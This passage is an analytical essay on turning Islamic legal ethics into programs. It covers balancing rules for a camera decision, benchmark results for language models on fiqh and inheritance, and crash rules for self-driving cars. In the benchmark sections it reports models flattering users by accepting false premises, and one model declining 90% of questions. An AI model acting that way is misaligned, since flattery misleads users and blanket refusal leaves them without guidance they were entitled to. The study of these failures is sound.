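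Programmers would recognise this structure as constrained optimisation, in which a program discards the forbidden options and then picks the best of those that remain. It seems the most workable of the proposals. However, Elmahjub also gives physicians room for judgment because he presumes that they are competent, informed and empathetic, which nobody could presume of a program.

### Balancing in five steps

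The jurisprudence of balancing (fiqh al-muwazanat) is a modern name for the welfare-based method. Elmahjub credits it to the Egyptian scholar Yusuf al-Qaradawi, who largely followed Ibn Abd al-Salam. Al-Qaradawi relied on older legal maxims, such as the rule that people may tolerate a lesser harm to prevent a greater one, or a confined harm to prevent a widespread one.

AbuTaleb and colleagues set five conditions for applying the method to AI. Each condition has classical roots, though the set of five is a recent arrangement. They work through one case in full, which is whether AI should issue fatwas:

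1. **Identify the purposes and their levels.** Sound guidance protects religion, the highest purpose, as a necessity. Easier access to guidance is only a refinement.
2. **Check which legal category the case belongs to.** Issuing a fatwa requires a qualified person's judgment, but even a child may pass on an established ruling by reading it aloud. AI can at most do the latter.
3. **Study the facts.** Developers can change a system overnight without users noticing, and even its makers cannot fully explain its answers.
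4. **Consider the consequences.** People may stop consulting scholars, and religious understanding may drift towards whatever views dominate online.
5. **Set priorities.** Wide, severe and certain harms come first, and the case for using AI weakens if there are alternatives. Here there is one, since AI could assist scholars without replacing them.

They conclude that AI must not issue fatwas on its own, but that it may help scholars with research and teach settled rulings, with clear disclaimers and scholarly review.

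The first step largely determines the conclusion, because it classes easier access as a refinement and false guidance as a threat to a necessity. Yet AbuTaleb and colleagues also report that many Muslims in minority communities have no scholar to ask, so their alternative to AI is no guidance. A jurist could reasonably class access as a need for those people, or even as a necessity. The fifth step ranks definite harms above speculative benefits, but the decline of scholarly authority, which it treats as a definite harm, is also a prediction.

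An older ruling shows how leaving out one question can decide the outcome. Rashid Rida, an influential early twentieth-century reformer, permitted Russian Muslims to fight for Russia in its war with Japan. According to Elmahjub, he compared the benefits of fighting with the oppression that Muslims might face if they refused, but did not ask whether the war was just. A program would have the same weakness, because it can weigh only the effects that someone has included.

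Police can use facial recognition to find missing children, and governments can use it to persecute minorities, as China has done with the Uyghurs. AbuTaleb and colleagues describe this conflict but leave scholars to determine which policy does less harm. A machine would need a way to compare the harms of each policy.

### Programming the balance

To automate a choice of this kind, people would have to give the program four things: the available options, an estimate of how each option affects each purpose, a list of acts that the texts clearly forbid, and a rule for combining the estimates. Changing the combining rule can reverse the decision even when everyone agrees on the facts.

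Suppose a town is considering a safety camera at a road crossing. The camera would lower the yearly chance of a death there from 10 in 10,000 to 7 in 10,000. It would cost $2,000 a year and make a million recordings of passers-by, nearly all of whom have done nothing wrong. The lower risk serves life, and the expense counts against property. Being recorded affects honour, which can be placed under lineage, as Setia suggests.

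Someone has to check for a prohibition before any weighing. The Quran forbids spying (49:12), so if a jurist decides that recording everyone at a crossing is spying, the program must reject the camera without weighing it. If the jurist decides that it is not, the weighing can begin.

A strict ranking compares the options on one purpose at a time:

```
for each purpose, in order (religion, life, intellect, lineage, property):
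    if the options differ on this purpose:
        choose the better option and stop
```

The camera makes no difference to religion, so the program moves on to life. The risk to life is seven with the camera and ten without it, so the program installs the camera and stops before evaluating the recordings or the price. It would make the same choice if the camera cost $2 billion, or if it lowered the risk by one in a billion, because under a strict ranking any reduction in the risk to life outweighs any cost to property.

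The rule gives equally extreme results one place higher in the ranking. If the crossing is next to a mosque and the camera causes a single worshipper to stay away, the options now differ on religion, so the program leaves the crossing without a camera. In practice the lower purposes would almost never count, because two estimated risks are rarely exactly equal.

The classical ranking gives little support for letting every small change in the risk of death override everything lower on the list. Al-Shatibi ruled that a person in fear of death may steal, but that ruling concerns a grave and immediate threat to life.

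A weighted sum avoids the problem by converting every effect into one unit. Suppose the town values preventing a death at $10 million and treats each recording as a harm worth r dollars:

`score = 10,000,000 × 0.0003 − 2,000 − 1,000,000 × r`
`      = 1,000 − 1,000,000 × r`

The score is positive only if r is below $0.001, so the town should install the camera only if not being recorded is worth less than a tenth of a cent to a passer-by. The five purposes don't determine whether it is.

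Setia objects to the common unit itself. If goods differ in kind, people cannot reduce them to a single measure, and "the greatest good" has no definite meaning. He thinks only revelation can put them in order. But an order without quantities would be the strict ranking again. With these weights, the sum would also justify one certain death to save a little over $10 million in property, which al-Ghazali would have rejected. A programmer could prevent this with a constraint, as in Elmahjub's combined approach.

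The three levels soften the strict ranking of purposes if the program compares levels first. AbuTaleb and colleagues reason this way when they treat easier access to religious guidance as a refinement, even though it serves the highest purpose. A jurist might say the crossing is already fairly safe, so the camera's benefit to life is a refinement, while freedom from constant recording is a need. Because a need outranks a refinement, the program would then reject the camera.

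| Combining rule | What decides the case | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Strict ranking of purposes | Any difference in the risk to life | Install |
| Weighted sum | The value placed on one recording | Install only if it is below $0.001 |
| Levels first, then purposes | Whether the gain in safety is a refinement | Reject if it is |

This is closer to how people reason about safety, but the result depends on how the question is framed. One camera prevents 0.0003 deaths a year. A national scheme of 10,000 such cameras would prevent three, and few jurists would class saving three lives a year as a refinement. A program would reject every camera if it judged them one by one, but would probably install them all if it judged the scheme as a whole.

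### The virtue-based alternative

Amana Raquib, who teaches ethics at the Institute of Business Administration in Karachi, doubts that anyone should assess a camera on its own. In Notre Dame's *Tech on Earth Features Dr. Amana Raquib on ‘Islam and Postmodern Technology’*, she says she could not usefully advise on a single technology because each one is connected to others and to the values behind them.

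Raquib and her co-authors propose an approach that combines the five purposes with virtue ethics, the branch of moral philosophy concerned with character. They argue that any calculation of benefit carries the biases of the person who makes it, and that nobody can add up all the future effects of a technology. They want designers to ask why people need a technology and what sort of people it will make them. In their approach, the purposes are the goals, and good character enables designers and users to pursue them. They place virtues such as honesty, self-control and humility under the purpose of protecting religion, as part of purifying the self (tazkiya).

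They still judge harms. In their scheme, faster medical diagnosis by AI is a refinement, while life, which a wrong diagnosis threatens, is a necessity. So speed alone cannot justify the software if it puts more lives at risk than a human doctor would. They also oppose risk scores in criminal sentencing, on the principle that the law blocks the means to a serious harm.

At the crossing, this approach would have the town ask why drivers go so fast and whether residents want to live under constant observation. Those may well be better questions than the price of a recording, but they are for a town council, and the answers would not give a camera or a car a procedure to follow. The approach also has little basis in jurisprudence. Elmahjub notes that the jurists he studied asked what a person should do and paid little attention to what sort of person to be, although the philosopher Miskawayh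 (d. 1030) brought Aristotle's account of virtue into Islamic ethics.

Elmahjub's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Islamic Ethics* argues that Islamic jurisprudence can support building AI infrastructure to maximise utility, and can equally support refusing to treat utility as the only measure. Raquib responded in *Commentary on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Islamic Ethics* (2023). The reply, Elmahjub's *Navigating the Intersections of AI and Islamic Ethics* (2023), lists four disagreements: the meaning of maslaha, the understanding of AI across disciplines, Elmahjub's representation of standard Islamic values, and the use of jurisprudence to assess technology. The dispute over maslaha matters most for programming. In Raquib's framework, what counts as a harm depends on the five purposes rather than an individual's preferences.

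### Are the purposes too general?

Nearly everyone favours protecting life and property, so a critic could say that the five purposes rule out very little. The camera example supports this criticism, because the same list justified both installing the camera and rejecting it.

AbuTaleb and colleagues accept that the general purposes are too broad to regulate an algorithm directly, so they propose narrowing them in stages. Scholars and engineers might start with the preservation of intellect and derive the aim that AI should support human moral reasoning openly and not replace it by deception. They might then derive design rules from that aim, such as requiring a system to disclose its limitations and refer personal religious questions to a qualified scholar.

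A town could use the same method to derive an aim for its road cameras from the purposes of protecting life and honour: they should detect collisions without identifying people. An engineer could then design a camera that blurs faces and deletes its footage after a day unless there has been a crash. This keeps most of the safety benefit and removes most of the intrusion, so the town may no longer need to put a value on the harm of being recorded. The purposes are more useful here for finding a better option than they were as a formula for choosing between two bad ones.

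However, the design rule does not follow logically from the purposes, so someone had to choose a day over a week. The people who wrote the rule reasoned from the purposes, and the camera executes it like any other rule.

Setia raises a more basic difficulty, which is that the purposes are a summary of particular rulings. Jurists arrived at them by surveying many rulings and identifying what they had in common, so a jurist deciding whether something is truly beneficial in a new case still has to examine the detailed textual evidence. This is a serious problem for a program that has only the summary, because many different sets of weights would fit the same old rulings but give different answers in a new case.

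One classical jurist, Najm al-Din al-Tufi (d. 1316), argued that once jurists have determined what is good (maslaha), it prevails over every other source, including scripture. His view remained marginal until modern reformers took it up. He exempted worship and rules with fixed quantities, such as the shares of inheritance. These are the parts of the law that programmers have found easiest to encode. Elmahjub points out that, for the rest of the law, al-Tufi gave no concrete example of a text diverging from the good.

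## How well do language models know and apply Islamic law?

The best language models tested by early 2026 could answer many questions about fiqh, but they were unreliable on exact details and seldom indicated when they lacked an answer. The leading model got 89% of fiqh questions right in multiple-choice tests, while the best average score on open questions about particular law books was 68%. Developers have since released newer models, so these scores may understate what a user would get at the end of 2026.

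The two errors that matter most are hallucination and sycophancy. A hallucination is invented content that a model presents as fact. In mid-2025, for example, ChatGPT would tell users that washing the knees was a preferred step of ablution, which no school teaches (Kadous, Elsayed and colleagues, *Ansari*, 2026). Sycophancy is a model's tendency to go along with a user's mistake, for instance by explaining a misremembered rule as if it were correct.

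### Nine models and 38 law books

*IslamicLegalBench* (Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on the law of seven schools: the four large Sunni schools, the Twelver and Zaydi Shia schools, and the Zahiri school. An expert in Islamic law read 38 books, the oldest from the eighth century, and wrote 271 questions with answers. The team turned these into 718 test questions of 13 types, ranging from naming a book's author to identifying the legal cause of a ruling. The models answered in English without searching any texts. Another model, OpenAI's o3, compared each answer with the expert's and marked it right only if it contained every core element.

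These are the results when the prompt included a few worked examples:

| Model | Right | Hallucination | False premises accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67.65% | 21.25% | 17.65% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.63% | 19.18% | 7.84% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.79% | 27.53% | 7.84% |
| Grok-4 | 61.69% | 27.61% | 25.49% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 54.21% | 33.75% | 60.78% |
| Qwen3 235B | 48.87% | 38.10% | 47.06% |
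| Llama 4 Maverick | 46.78% | 31.72% | 41.18% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32.72% | 59.21% | 86.27% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.96% | 57.44% | 72.55% |

The first column is the average of the 13 task scores, so a task with five questions counts as much as a task with 267. If every question counted equally, GPT-5 would score 77% (553 of 718). That figure is probably too high, because the 267 questions in the largest task ask only whether a named book discusses a given concept. Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest model overall, got 98% of them right, but only 21% of the questions about who wrote the books. The answer in the largest task is probably nearly always yes, since the expert drew the questions from passages in those books.

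The averaging also affects one of the paper's main conclusions, that worked examples barely help. Elmahjub and colleagues report in their summary that only two of the nine models gained more than one percentage point from the examples, though their table shows four. GPT-5 gained 2.23 points, but its average would have fallen without two extra right answers in the five-question task. The conclusion may well be correct, but the small tasks make the examples' effect hard to measure.

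Hardly any model declined to answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined most often, at 3.66%, mostly on questions about which other jurists an author had mentioned.

### Why exact recall was harder than reasoning

GPT-5 averaged 76% on the tasks the expert labelled easy, 54% on the moderate ones and 65% on the hard ones. The moderate tasks include listing the conditions of a contract, and the hard ones include explaining the reason for a rule.

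Two questions about the same book, al-Quduri's eleventh-century Hanafi manual, show the difference. One question asks for Abu Hanifa's conditions for a valid salam contract, in which a buyer pays now for goods that the seller will deliver later. The reference answer has six:

1. a known type of goods
2. a known variety
3. a known description
4. a known quantity
5. a known delivery date
6. a known price, where the amount matters

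Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer included the specification of the goods, their quantity and the delivery date, but left out the requirement to know the amount of the price. It also included two extra requirements, that the goods be available and that the parties name a place of delivery. The answer was graded "partially correct", and both additions were marked as hallucinations. The second question was why the Hanafi school forbids selling one debt for another, and when it allows the sale. The model correctly gave uncertainty and the risk of usury as the reasons, and answered that one side must take possession of something at once.

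Elmahjub and colleagues attribute the gap to the models' training data. Discussions of usury and uncertainty appear in many places and in many different wordings, so a model can reconstruct the argument. A jurist's exact list may appear in only a few books, and a model that has not learned it produces a plausible list instead. They conclude that developers need to train models on far more classical law, because prompting cannot make up for texts missing from the training data.

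This is plausible, but the team also chose books that are less common online, to reduce the chance that models had memorised them. That choice partly explains the low recall scores. Grading also contributes, because a list has to match item by item, while an essay can cover the core elements in many ways.

Another problem with the salam question is that both "hallucinated" conditions are genuine Hanafi law. The *Hidaya*, a twelfth-century manual that builds on al-Quduri's, lists seven conditions from Abu Hanifa. The seventh is naming the place of delivery when the goods are costly to transport. Hanafi jurists also require the goods to be available from the time of the contract until delivery. The model's answer deserved to lose marks for leaving out the price, but nothing in it was invented. One question cannot show how common such scoring errors are, but it does show that the test's hallucination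 rate measures departures from a reference answer, some of which may be correct.

### Questions with a mistake built in

To test sycophancy, Elmahjub and colleagues included 51 questions with a false premise. One asks how a "major Maliki work" organises the law, when the book is Hanafi. Another includes the claim that a marriage requires four male witnesses and asks what happens if only three attend. GPT-OSS-120B accepted the premise in 44 of the 51, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each accepted it in four. The worked examples raised the average acceptance rate from 37% to 41%.

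Lack of knowledge probably explains much of this. All but six of the questions misstate a book's school, author or century, and a model cannot correct the user without the right information. The models with the lowest overall scores also accepted the most false premises, which fits this explanation. The marriage question is closer to a mistake a worshipper might make, but six questions of that kind are too few to rank nine models.

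Kadous and colleagues run Ansari, an Islamic assistant that searches religious texts before it answers. The benchmark paper reports that Ansari challenged 96.1% of the false premises when it ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, a newer model than any in the table. Ansari's developers report that adding a one-page instruction to stand firm raised its score from 0.48 to 0.84 on JaleesBench, which tests whether an assistant keeps to an appropriate position when a user pushes back. Sycophancy therefore seems easier to reduce than ignorance of the law.

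### Inheritance, one step at a time

Inheritance questions have definite answers that graders can check. The QIAS 2025 shared task, a competition for research teams, used multiple-choice questions with six options, and a version of Qwen3 with extra training on such problems scored highest. However, researchers found that a model could choose the right option after legally invalid reasoning. *MAWARITH* therefore requires models to give their reasoning as well. Its 12,500 Arabic cases come from an online inheritance calculator, and experts reviewed the results and added explanations. The test uses 500 of these cases.

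The score follows the steps of the calculation, with three tenths each for the heirs, their shares and the final division, and a tenth for recognising whether the shares need adjusting. The results were:

| Model | Score out of 1 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.901 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.437 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.391 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.390 |
| Fanar-Sadiq | 0.368 |
| Fanar-C-2-27B | 0.328 |

Gemini's score of 0.901 includes partial credit for each correct step. The model got the heirs, the shares and the adjustment all right in 372 of the 500 cases, or 74%. The other models mostly failed at the first step, and each identified the heirs perfectly in less than a quarter of the cases. They often let distant relatives inherit when a closer one should have blocked them, such as a brother when the dead man had a son. Some models had misread Arabic kinship terms such as "son's son's daughters",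 so the researchers supplied the relatives as a separate list, but the models still let the wrong relatives inherit.

The scoring is also lenient. The paper puts shares on a scale from 0 to 1 and accepts any answer within 0.1 of the reference, so an answer can be off by a tenth of the whole estate. In the earlier example of a husband and two sisters, the husband gets 3/7 under Sunni law and 1/2 under Twelver law, a difference of about 0.07. Under the published rule, the Twelver division would therefore be marked correct when the reference answer is Sunni.

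*CVPD at QIAS 2026* (2026) describes an entry to the following year's competition that combines 100,000 computer-generated cases, a search of source texts and a fixed program that checks the output. Using a program for the checking makes sense because the calculator behind *MAWARITH* can already solve a case once someone has entered the relatives correctly.

### Answering with and without the text

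*A Multi-Task, Multi-Discipline Benchmark for Evaluating Large Language Models* (Gaben, Sbahi and colleagues, 2026) presents IslamicTurathBench, which covers classical Islamic scholarship more widely. Its 3,465 Arabic questions draw on 35 works in seven fields, including theology, Sufism and the Prophet's biography. Only about a seventh of the questions concern fiqh, and the fiqh books all belong to the Shafi'i tradition, so the overall score is a weak measure of a model's knowledge of Islamic law.

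In tests of ten language models between December 2025 and March 2026, Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.889 out of 1, GPT-5.1 scored 0.826, and the smallest model, ALLaM-2-7B, scored 0.543. Scores depended heavily on the form of the question. The models averaged 0.84 when given the relevant passage, 0.81 on multiple-choice questions, and 0.57 when they had to write an answer from memory. People who consult a chatbot about religion usually ask questions of this last kind, without supplying a passage or a list of options.

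Three professors of Islamic studies answered 148 of the questions without consulting any books. They scored 0.754 overall, against 0.900 for Gemini 3 Pro on the same questions. The gap nearly disappeared on answers from memory, where the professors scored 0.748 and the model 0.771. The professors did worst, at 0.632, when they had the passage to read. Having the text is unlikely to have reduced their understanding, so they may have written shorter answers than the graders wanted. The comparison does not show that a model understands fiqh better than a professor.

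### Languages and schools

FiqhQA, an earlier test from 2025, contains 960 questions about worship in English and Arabic. According to Elmahjub and colleagues, GPT-4o was the most accurate model, with 46% right in English but only 28% in Arabic, the language of the classical sources. It also did much better on Hanafi rulings (56%) than on Maliki ones (37%), perhaps because Hanafi answers are more common on English-language websites. A Gemini model was wrong only 1% of the time, but it was not very useful because it declined to answer 90% of the time.

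It is hard to tell whether these gaps have closed. IslamicLegalBench is in English and the other tests described here are in Arabic, so no test has the same questions in both languages. In *IslamicMMLU*, Abdelaal, Al Haffar and colleagues (2026) also criticise FiqhQA because a single language model generated its reference answers.

Their own multiple-choice test includes 3,200 fiqh questions with one right answer each. Of the 26 models they tested, Gemini 3 Flash scored highest on these, at 89.1%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored lowest, at 45.2%. Another 800 questions ask for a ruling without naming a school. Each has four valid answers, one from each Sunni school, so a model's choices show which school it tends to follow.

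Gemini 3 Flash divided its choices almost evenly, while GPT-5.1 chose the Hanbali answer 35.6% of the time. Abdelaal and colleagues report that only Claude Opus 4.5 shows a statistically significant preference after correcting for the testing of 26 models. This is hard to reconcile with their GPT-5.1 figure, because 35.6% of 800 answers is about 285, while an even split would give 200. Such a large gap is very unlikely to be chance. The models built for Arabic leaned towards the Hanafi school, which Abdelaal and colleagues tentatively attribute to training data from the Gulf. That seems doubtful, since the Hanbali school is dominant in Saudi Arabia and Qatar.

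A model's preference for one school of law matters less to a user than whether the model discloses it. Shafi'i jurists consider congregational prayer a communal obligation, Maliki jurists consider it recommended, and Hanbali jurists consider it an individual obligation. A good answer to someone who has not named a school would mention this disagreement, but a model cannot do so when it has to choose one option on a multiple-choice test.

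The other tests mostly avoid the problem by narrowing the question. IslamicLegalBench names a book, and *MAWARITH* follows the majority opinion. Gaben and colleagues specify a source, author or school where necessary, and accept any item from a fixed list on 32 of their questions. Narrowing the question makes grading fairer, but it also means the chatbot no longer has to find out which school the user follows.

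### May one model grade another?

A model can grade reasonably well if it has a complete and correct reference answer, because it only has to compare two texts rather than settle a point of law. Elmahjub and colleagues had two experts regrade 140 answers without seeing o3's marks, and report about 82% agreement across the experts and the model. But o3 had graded nearly 13,000 answers, so the experts checked only about 1% of them. Experts who work from the same reference answers might also miss mistakes in them, such as the missing condition in the salam question.

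The hallucination figures are also inconsistent with the grading rules, under which every wrong answer counts as a hallucination. On the 17 questions about legal maxims, GPT-5 has four wrong answers but only one hallucination.

Gaben and colleagues used two graders, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and sent an answer to a third model when their scores differed by more than 0.2. This happened with 18.4% of the open answers. Before the final tests, they also used low scores and disagreements between graders to find suspicious questions. Experts reviewed 462 of these and corrected 112. This may be the best use of a model as a grader, since it directs the experts' time to where the test itself might be wrong.

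However, the design may have favoured Gemini 3 Pro, which came first. The team used Gemini 2.5 Pro to draft questions, and two of the three graders were Gemini models. Biased grading cannot explain the whole lead, because Gemini 3 Pro also came first on the multiple-choice questions, which a simple script marked.

### Do vetted texts and specialised models help?

With retrieval, a program searches a chosen collection of texts and gives the model the relevant passages before it answers. The Fanar models from Qatar allow a rough comparison, because researchers tested both the general model and *Fanar-Sadiq*, the Islamic version with retrieval:

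| Test | General Fanar (27B) | Fanar-Sadiq | Best general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|---|
| IslamicMMLU, fiqh | 59.5% | 77.4% | 89.1% (Gemini 3 Flash) |
| IslamicTurathBench | 0.634 | 0.746 | 0.889 (Gemini 3 Pro) |
| MAWARITH | 0.328 | 0.368 | 0.901 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |

The specialised system did better on all three, but never as well as the best general-purpose model. Its low score on inheritance is surprising, because its design includes a coded inheritance calculator. *MAWARITH* mentions only the system's retrieval of rules, so the calculator may not have run in the test.

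Training a model on Arabic was not enough by itself to make it do well on every test of Islamic law. *Jais 2* (2026) reports that its 70-billion-parameter Arabic model scored 80.71% on the general-knowledge part of the QIAS task, but a general-purpose model, Qwen2.5-72B, did best on the inheritance part. Jais 2 scored 64.4% on Abdelaal and colleagues' fiqh questions.

Ansari adds retrieval to a stronger model. It searches the Quran, hadith collections, Quranic commentary and a fiqh encyclopedia of about 18,000 pages, and its instructions forbid it to cite hadith it has not retrieved. Using Gemini 3.1 Pro, it scored 64.5% on IslamicLegalBench with a hallucination rate of 21.4%, about the same as GPT-5 without retrieval. One reason it did no better may be that an encyclopedia does not record what each of the benchmark's 38 books says. Kadous and colleagues give no score for Gemini 3.1 Pro alone,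 so these figures do not show how much the retrieval contributed.

Their strongest evidence is a trial during Ramadan in which human raters found no hallucinations in 34 answers. Even if the true rate were 8%, a trial of this size would have no hallucinations about one time in seventeen. Retrieval has not eliminated errors in secular law either. Elmahjub and colleagues cite a study in which two commercial legal research tools still hallucinated in 17% and 33% of their answers.

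### From knowing a ruling to applying it

A model can quote the right text and still misapply it. In one type of error that *MAWARITH* describes, someone dies leaving both parents and several half-sisters. The model gives the mother a third, citing Quran 4:11, but the same verse reduces her share to a sixth if the dead person had siblings. Although the half-sisters inherit nothing because the father blocks them, under the majority view they still reduce the mother's share, so the model gives her twice what she is due.

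Only 12 of the questions in IslamicLegalBench test whether a model can apply a rule to a new situation, such as whether the ban on selling what one does not own covers a car that the seller plans to buy next week. GPT-5 got nine right without worked examples and six with them, but 12 questions are too few to establish much.

Real users also leave out facts. Many of Ansari's users ask what to do, for example about anaesthesia during a fast. Before answering, a mufti could ask what kind of anaesthetic it was and which school the person follows. The benchmarks state the relevant facts in advance and score a single reply, so asking questions doesn't improve a model's score.

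## What should a self-driving car do when every option may kill someone?

The car should brake as hard as it can, which nobody in the Islamic or the Western debate disputes. The disagreement is over whether it may turn towards someone who would otherwise have been safe, if braking alone won't save the people ahead and turning would probably kill fewer people. A crash rule based on al-Ghazali's rulings would keep the car in its lane, while one based on Elmahjub's reading of al-Shatibi would turn it. Al-Shatibi's own text, however, gives that reading too little support.

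### The ship and the shield

In *al-Mustasfa*, his main work on legal theory, al-Ghazali forbids a ship's passengers to throw one of their number into the sea, even if the ship will otherwise sink with everyone aboard. In the same discussion, he considers an army that advances behind a shield of Muslim captives. If the defenders hold their fire, the invaders will overrun the Muslims and then kill the captives too. He is prepared to let the defenders shoot, although they would be killing innocent people themselves.

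He sets three conditions, and the shield meets all of them:

1. The benefit must be necessary. It has to protect something as basic as life, and there must be no other way to secure it. If the enemy is only sheltering in a fortress behind a captive, the attackers may not shoot, because they can leave the fortress alone.
2. The benefit must be certain. The defenders have to know that disaster will follow if they hold their fire, though al-Ghazali appears to accept a belief close to certainty when the danger is general.
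3. The benefit must be general, which means that it concerns the Muslim community as a whole. The ship fails here, because its passengers are a limited number of people and their drowning would not be the destruction of all Muslims.

He also objects that nothing singles out one passenger on the ship as the person to drown. The others could choose only by drawing lots, and he finds no basis in the law for choosing a victim that way.

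Elmahjub takes the ship case as evidence that al-Ghazali held every life sacred, and compares him to Immanuel Kant, who taught that nobody may treat a person merely as a means. The shield case is harder to reconcile with this interpretation. Sari Nusseibeh relies on it to interpret al-Ghazali as a utilitarian, and al-Ghazali partly supports this reading by arguing that the law aims to end killing where it can and to reduce it where it can't. A strict Kantian could not accept the shield ruling. The two rulings are most consistent if al-Ghazali held what philosophers call threshold deontology, in which a duty gives way only at an extreme, here when a whole community is about to perish.

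### Checking al-Shatibi

The trolley problem is a thought experiment in which a runaway tram will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. According to Elmahjub, al-Shatibi would divert it, because he held that it is right to sacrifice one life to save the majority.

This claim appears to rest on a single sentence. In the English translation, *Reconciliation of the Fundamentals of Islamic Law*, al-Shatibi weighs one life against many lost "in battle" and concludes that "the preservation of many lives is to be given a higher priority". The sentence directly follows two other cases in which preserving life takes lower priority, jihad and the execution of an apostate. The phrase "in battle" seems to translate the Arabic *muharib*, which usually means a brigand. If so, the one life is that of a robber who is killing travellers, not an innocent bystander.

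The surrounding argument is more useful to Elmahjub. Al-Shatibi observes that benefits in this world nearly always come mixed with harm, and that the law judges an act by whichever predominates. The jurist needs only a considered judgment about which does, not certainty. A jurist could extend this to a crash. But many of al-Shatibi's examples are acts such as eating, taking bitter medicine or amputating a diseased limb, where the person who suffers the harm also gets the benefit. Others are punishments meant to deter, such as executing a murderer, where others benefit but the person harmed is guilty. Elmahjub takes a large step beyond these examples by applying the argument to killing an innocent person for the sake of others.

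Al-Shatibi doubts that benefit and harm are ever exactly equal in the law, but says that if they were, the jurist would have to suspend judgment, since any preference would be a whim. A self-driving car with one pedestrian on each side cannot do the same, because it keeps moving even if its program makes no choice.

### One crash under each rule

Elmahjub and Qadir bring the duty-based and welfare-based views of life to the programming of cars and compare them with Western proposals. Each view can be turned into a short procedure:

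```
brake as hard as possible
list every path the car can still take

duty-based:     remove paths that steer into someone who was safe,
                then choose the path with the fewest expected deaths
welfare-based:  choose the path with the fewest expected deaths
```

Suppose three people are standing in the car's lane and one person in the next. If the car brakes fully and stays in its lane, each of the three has a 90% chance of dying. If it swerves, the three are safe, but the person in the next lane has a 60% chance of dying.

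`stay:    3 × 0.9 = 2.7 expected deaths`
`swerve:  1 × 0.6 = 0.6 expected deaths`

Under the welfare-based rule, the car swerves, which prevents 2.1 deaths on average. The duty-based rule excludes swerving before the car compares any numbers, so the car stays in its lane.

Al-Ghazali's exception for the shield might still rescue the swerve, so a jurist would have to test it against his conditions:

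| Condition | In this crash | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary | Lives are at stake, and the car is already braking as hard as it can | Yes |
| Certain | Someone will very probably die if the car stays | Arguable |
| General | The benefit goes to three people | No |

The third condition decides the case, as it would almost any crash. A burning tanker heading for a crowded tunnel might kill three hundred people, which is still far fewer than the whole community.

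If nobody acts, the passenger on the ship drowns with everyone else, and the invaders kill the captives anyway. The single pedestrian in the next lane, however, would live if the car didn't swerve. So if al-Ghazali forbids killing the passenger, he has even more reason to forbid killing the pedestrian.

A jurist could accept the ban on throwing passengers overboard and still hold that it doesn't apply to a car that swerves around three people and hits one in the next lane. The passengers need the man's weight off the ship, so they use his removal to save themselves. The car gains nothing from the person in the next lane, and the swerve would work better if the lane were empty. Many people who would never push a man off a bridge to stop a tram would still divert the tram onto another track where it would kill someone.

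### How far do the Islamic and Western rules differ?

Islamic and Western ethics hardly differ in this case. A Kantian duty not to kill leads to the same answer as the ship case, and utilitarianism leads to the same answer as the welfare-based reading of al-Shatibi. Western writers have also proposed mixtures of the two. *Philosophical grounds for regulating the lawful operation of autonomous vehicles* (Kasap, 2025) argues for compulsory settings that draw on both theories. These would give priority to reducing overall damage and would not discriminate by sex, wealth, age or race.

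| Rule | Why | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Al-Ghazali on the ship | The whole community is not at stake | Stay |
| Kantian duty | Nobody may kill one person to save others | Stay |
| Al-Shatibi, as Elmahjub reads him | Many lives outrank one | Swerve |
| Utilitarianism | 0.6 is less than 2.7 | Swerve |
| Kasap's mixture | It reduces the overall damage | Probably swerve |

Al-Ghazali derives the duty from revelation, while Kant derives it from reason, and they disagree about the human shield case. Al-Shatibi ranks religion above life, which no utilitarian has a reason to do. But these differences would seldom affect a car's decisions, because traffic rarely threatens a religion or an entire community.

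The most likely practical difference is over whose lives count. Classical jurists wrote the shield case about Muslim captives and a Muslim community. Ibn Abd al-Salam discussed a falling man who must crush one of several children, and asked whether it matters that one of them is not a Muslim. A programmer who encoded such distinctions would break Kasap's rule against discrimination and probably the law of many countries. The car would also have to guess a stranger's religion from a camera image. Leaving the distinctions out is also a choice, because the program then follows the structure of the classical argument without all of its content.

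### What sensors do to the condition of certainty

Al-Ghazali's defenders can see the army, but a car has only estimates, and the figure of 0.9 is based on several of them. If each of the three pedestrians has a 0.9 chance of dying, and those chances are independent, the chance that at least one would die is 1 − 0.1³ = 0.999, which is close to certain. But a single car would hit all three at about the same speed, so they might well live or die together, in which case the chance is only 0.9. Whether the three estimates pass a test of near-certainty therefore depends on an assumption that the sensors can't check.

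The car may also be wrong about what is ahead. Suppose it gives a probability, *q*, that the three shapes in the lane are people at all, and that it is sure about the person in the next lane. Staying now costs 2.7 × *q* expected deaths:

| Chance that the shapes are people | Expected deaths if the car stays | Expected deaths if it swerves | Welfare-based rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.70 | 0.60 | Swerve |
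| 0.7 | 1.89 | 0.60 | Swerve |
| 0.3 | 0.81 | 0.60 | Swerve |
| 0.2 | 0.54 | 0.60 | Stay |

Under this rule, the car swerves once the probability that the shapes are people exceeds 0.6 ÷ 2.7, or about 0.22. At 0.3 it would steer into a person who is certainly there to save three shapes that are probably shadows or bin bags. Few people would defend that in court, even though the arithmetic is right. The condition of certainty would prevent the swerve even at 0.7, because the chance that anyone will die in the lane is then no more than 0.7, which a jurist could hardly call certain or close to it.

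The condition can also lead to more deaths. At 0.7, the car would stay in its lane and kill an average of 1.89 people instead of 0.6. An engineer who wanted to meet the condition more often would need better sensors, because changing the legal rule wouldn't give the car more information.

*Algorithmic decision-making in AVs* (2019), a review of the engineering and ethics literature, notes that errors and delays in perception make it harder for a car to work out every possible outcome in the moments before a crash. It also notes that when duty-based rules conflict, or the car can't satisfy any of them, the program may fall back on an instruction such as "stop", even if stopping is not the safest thing to do.

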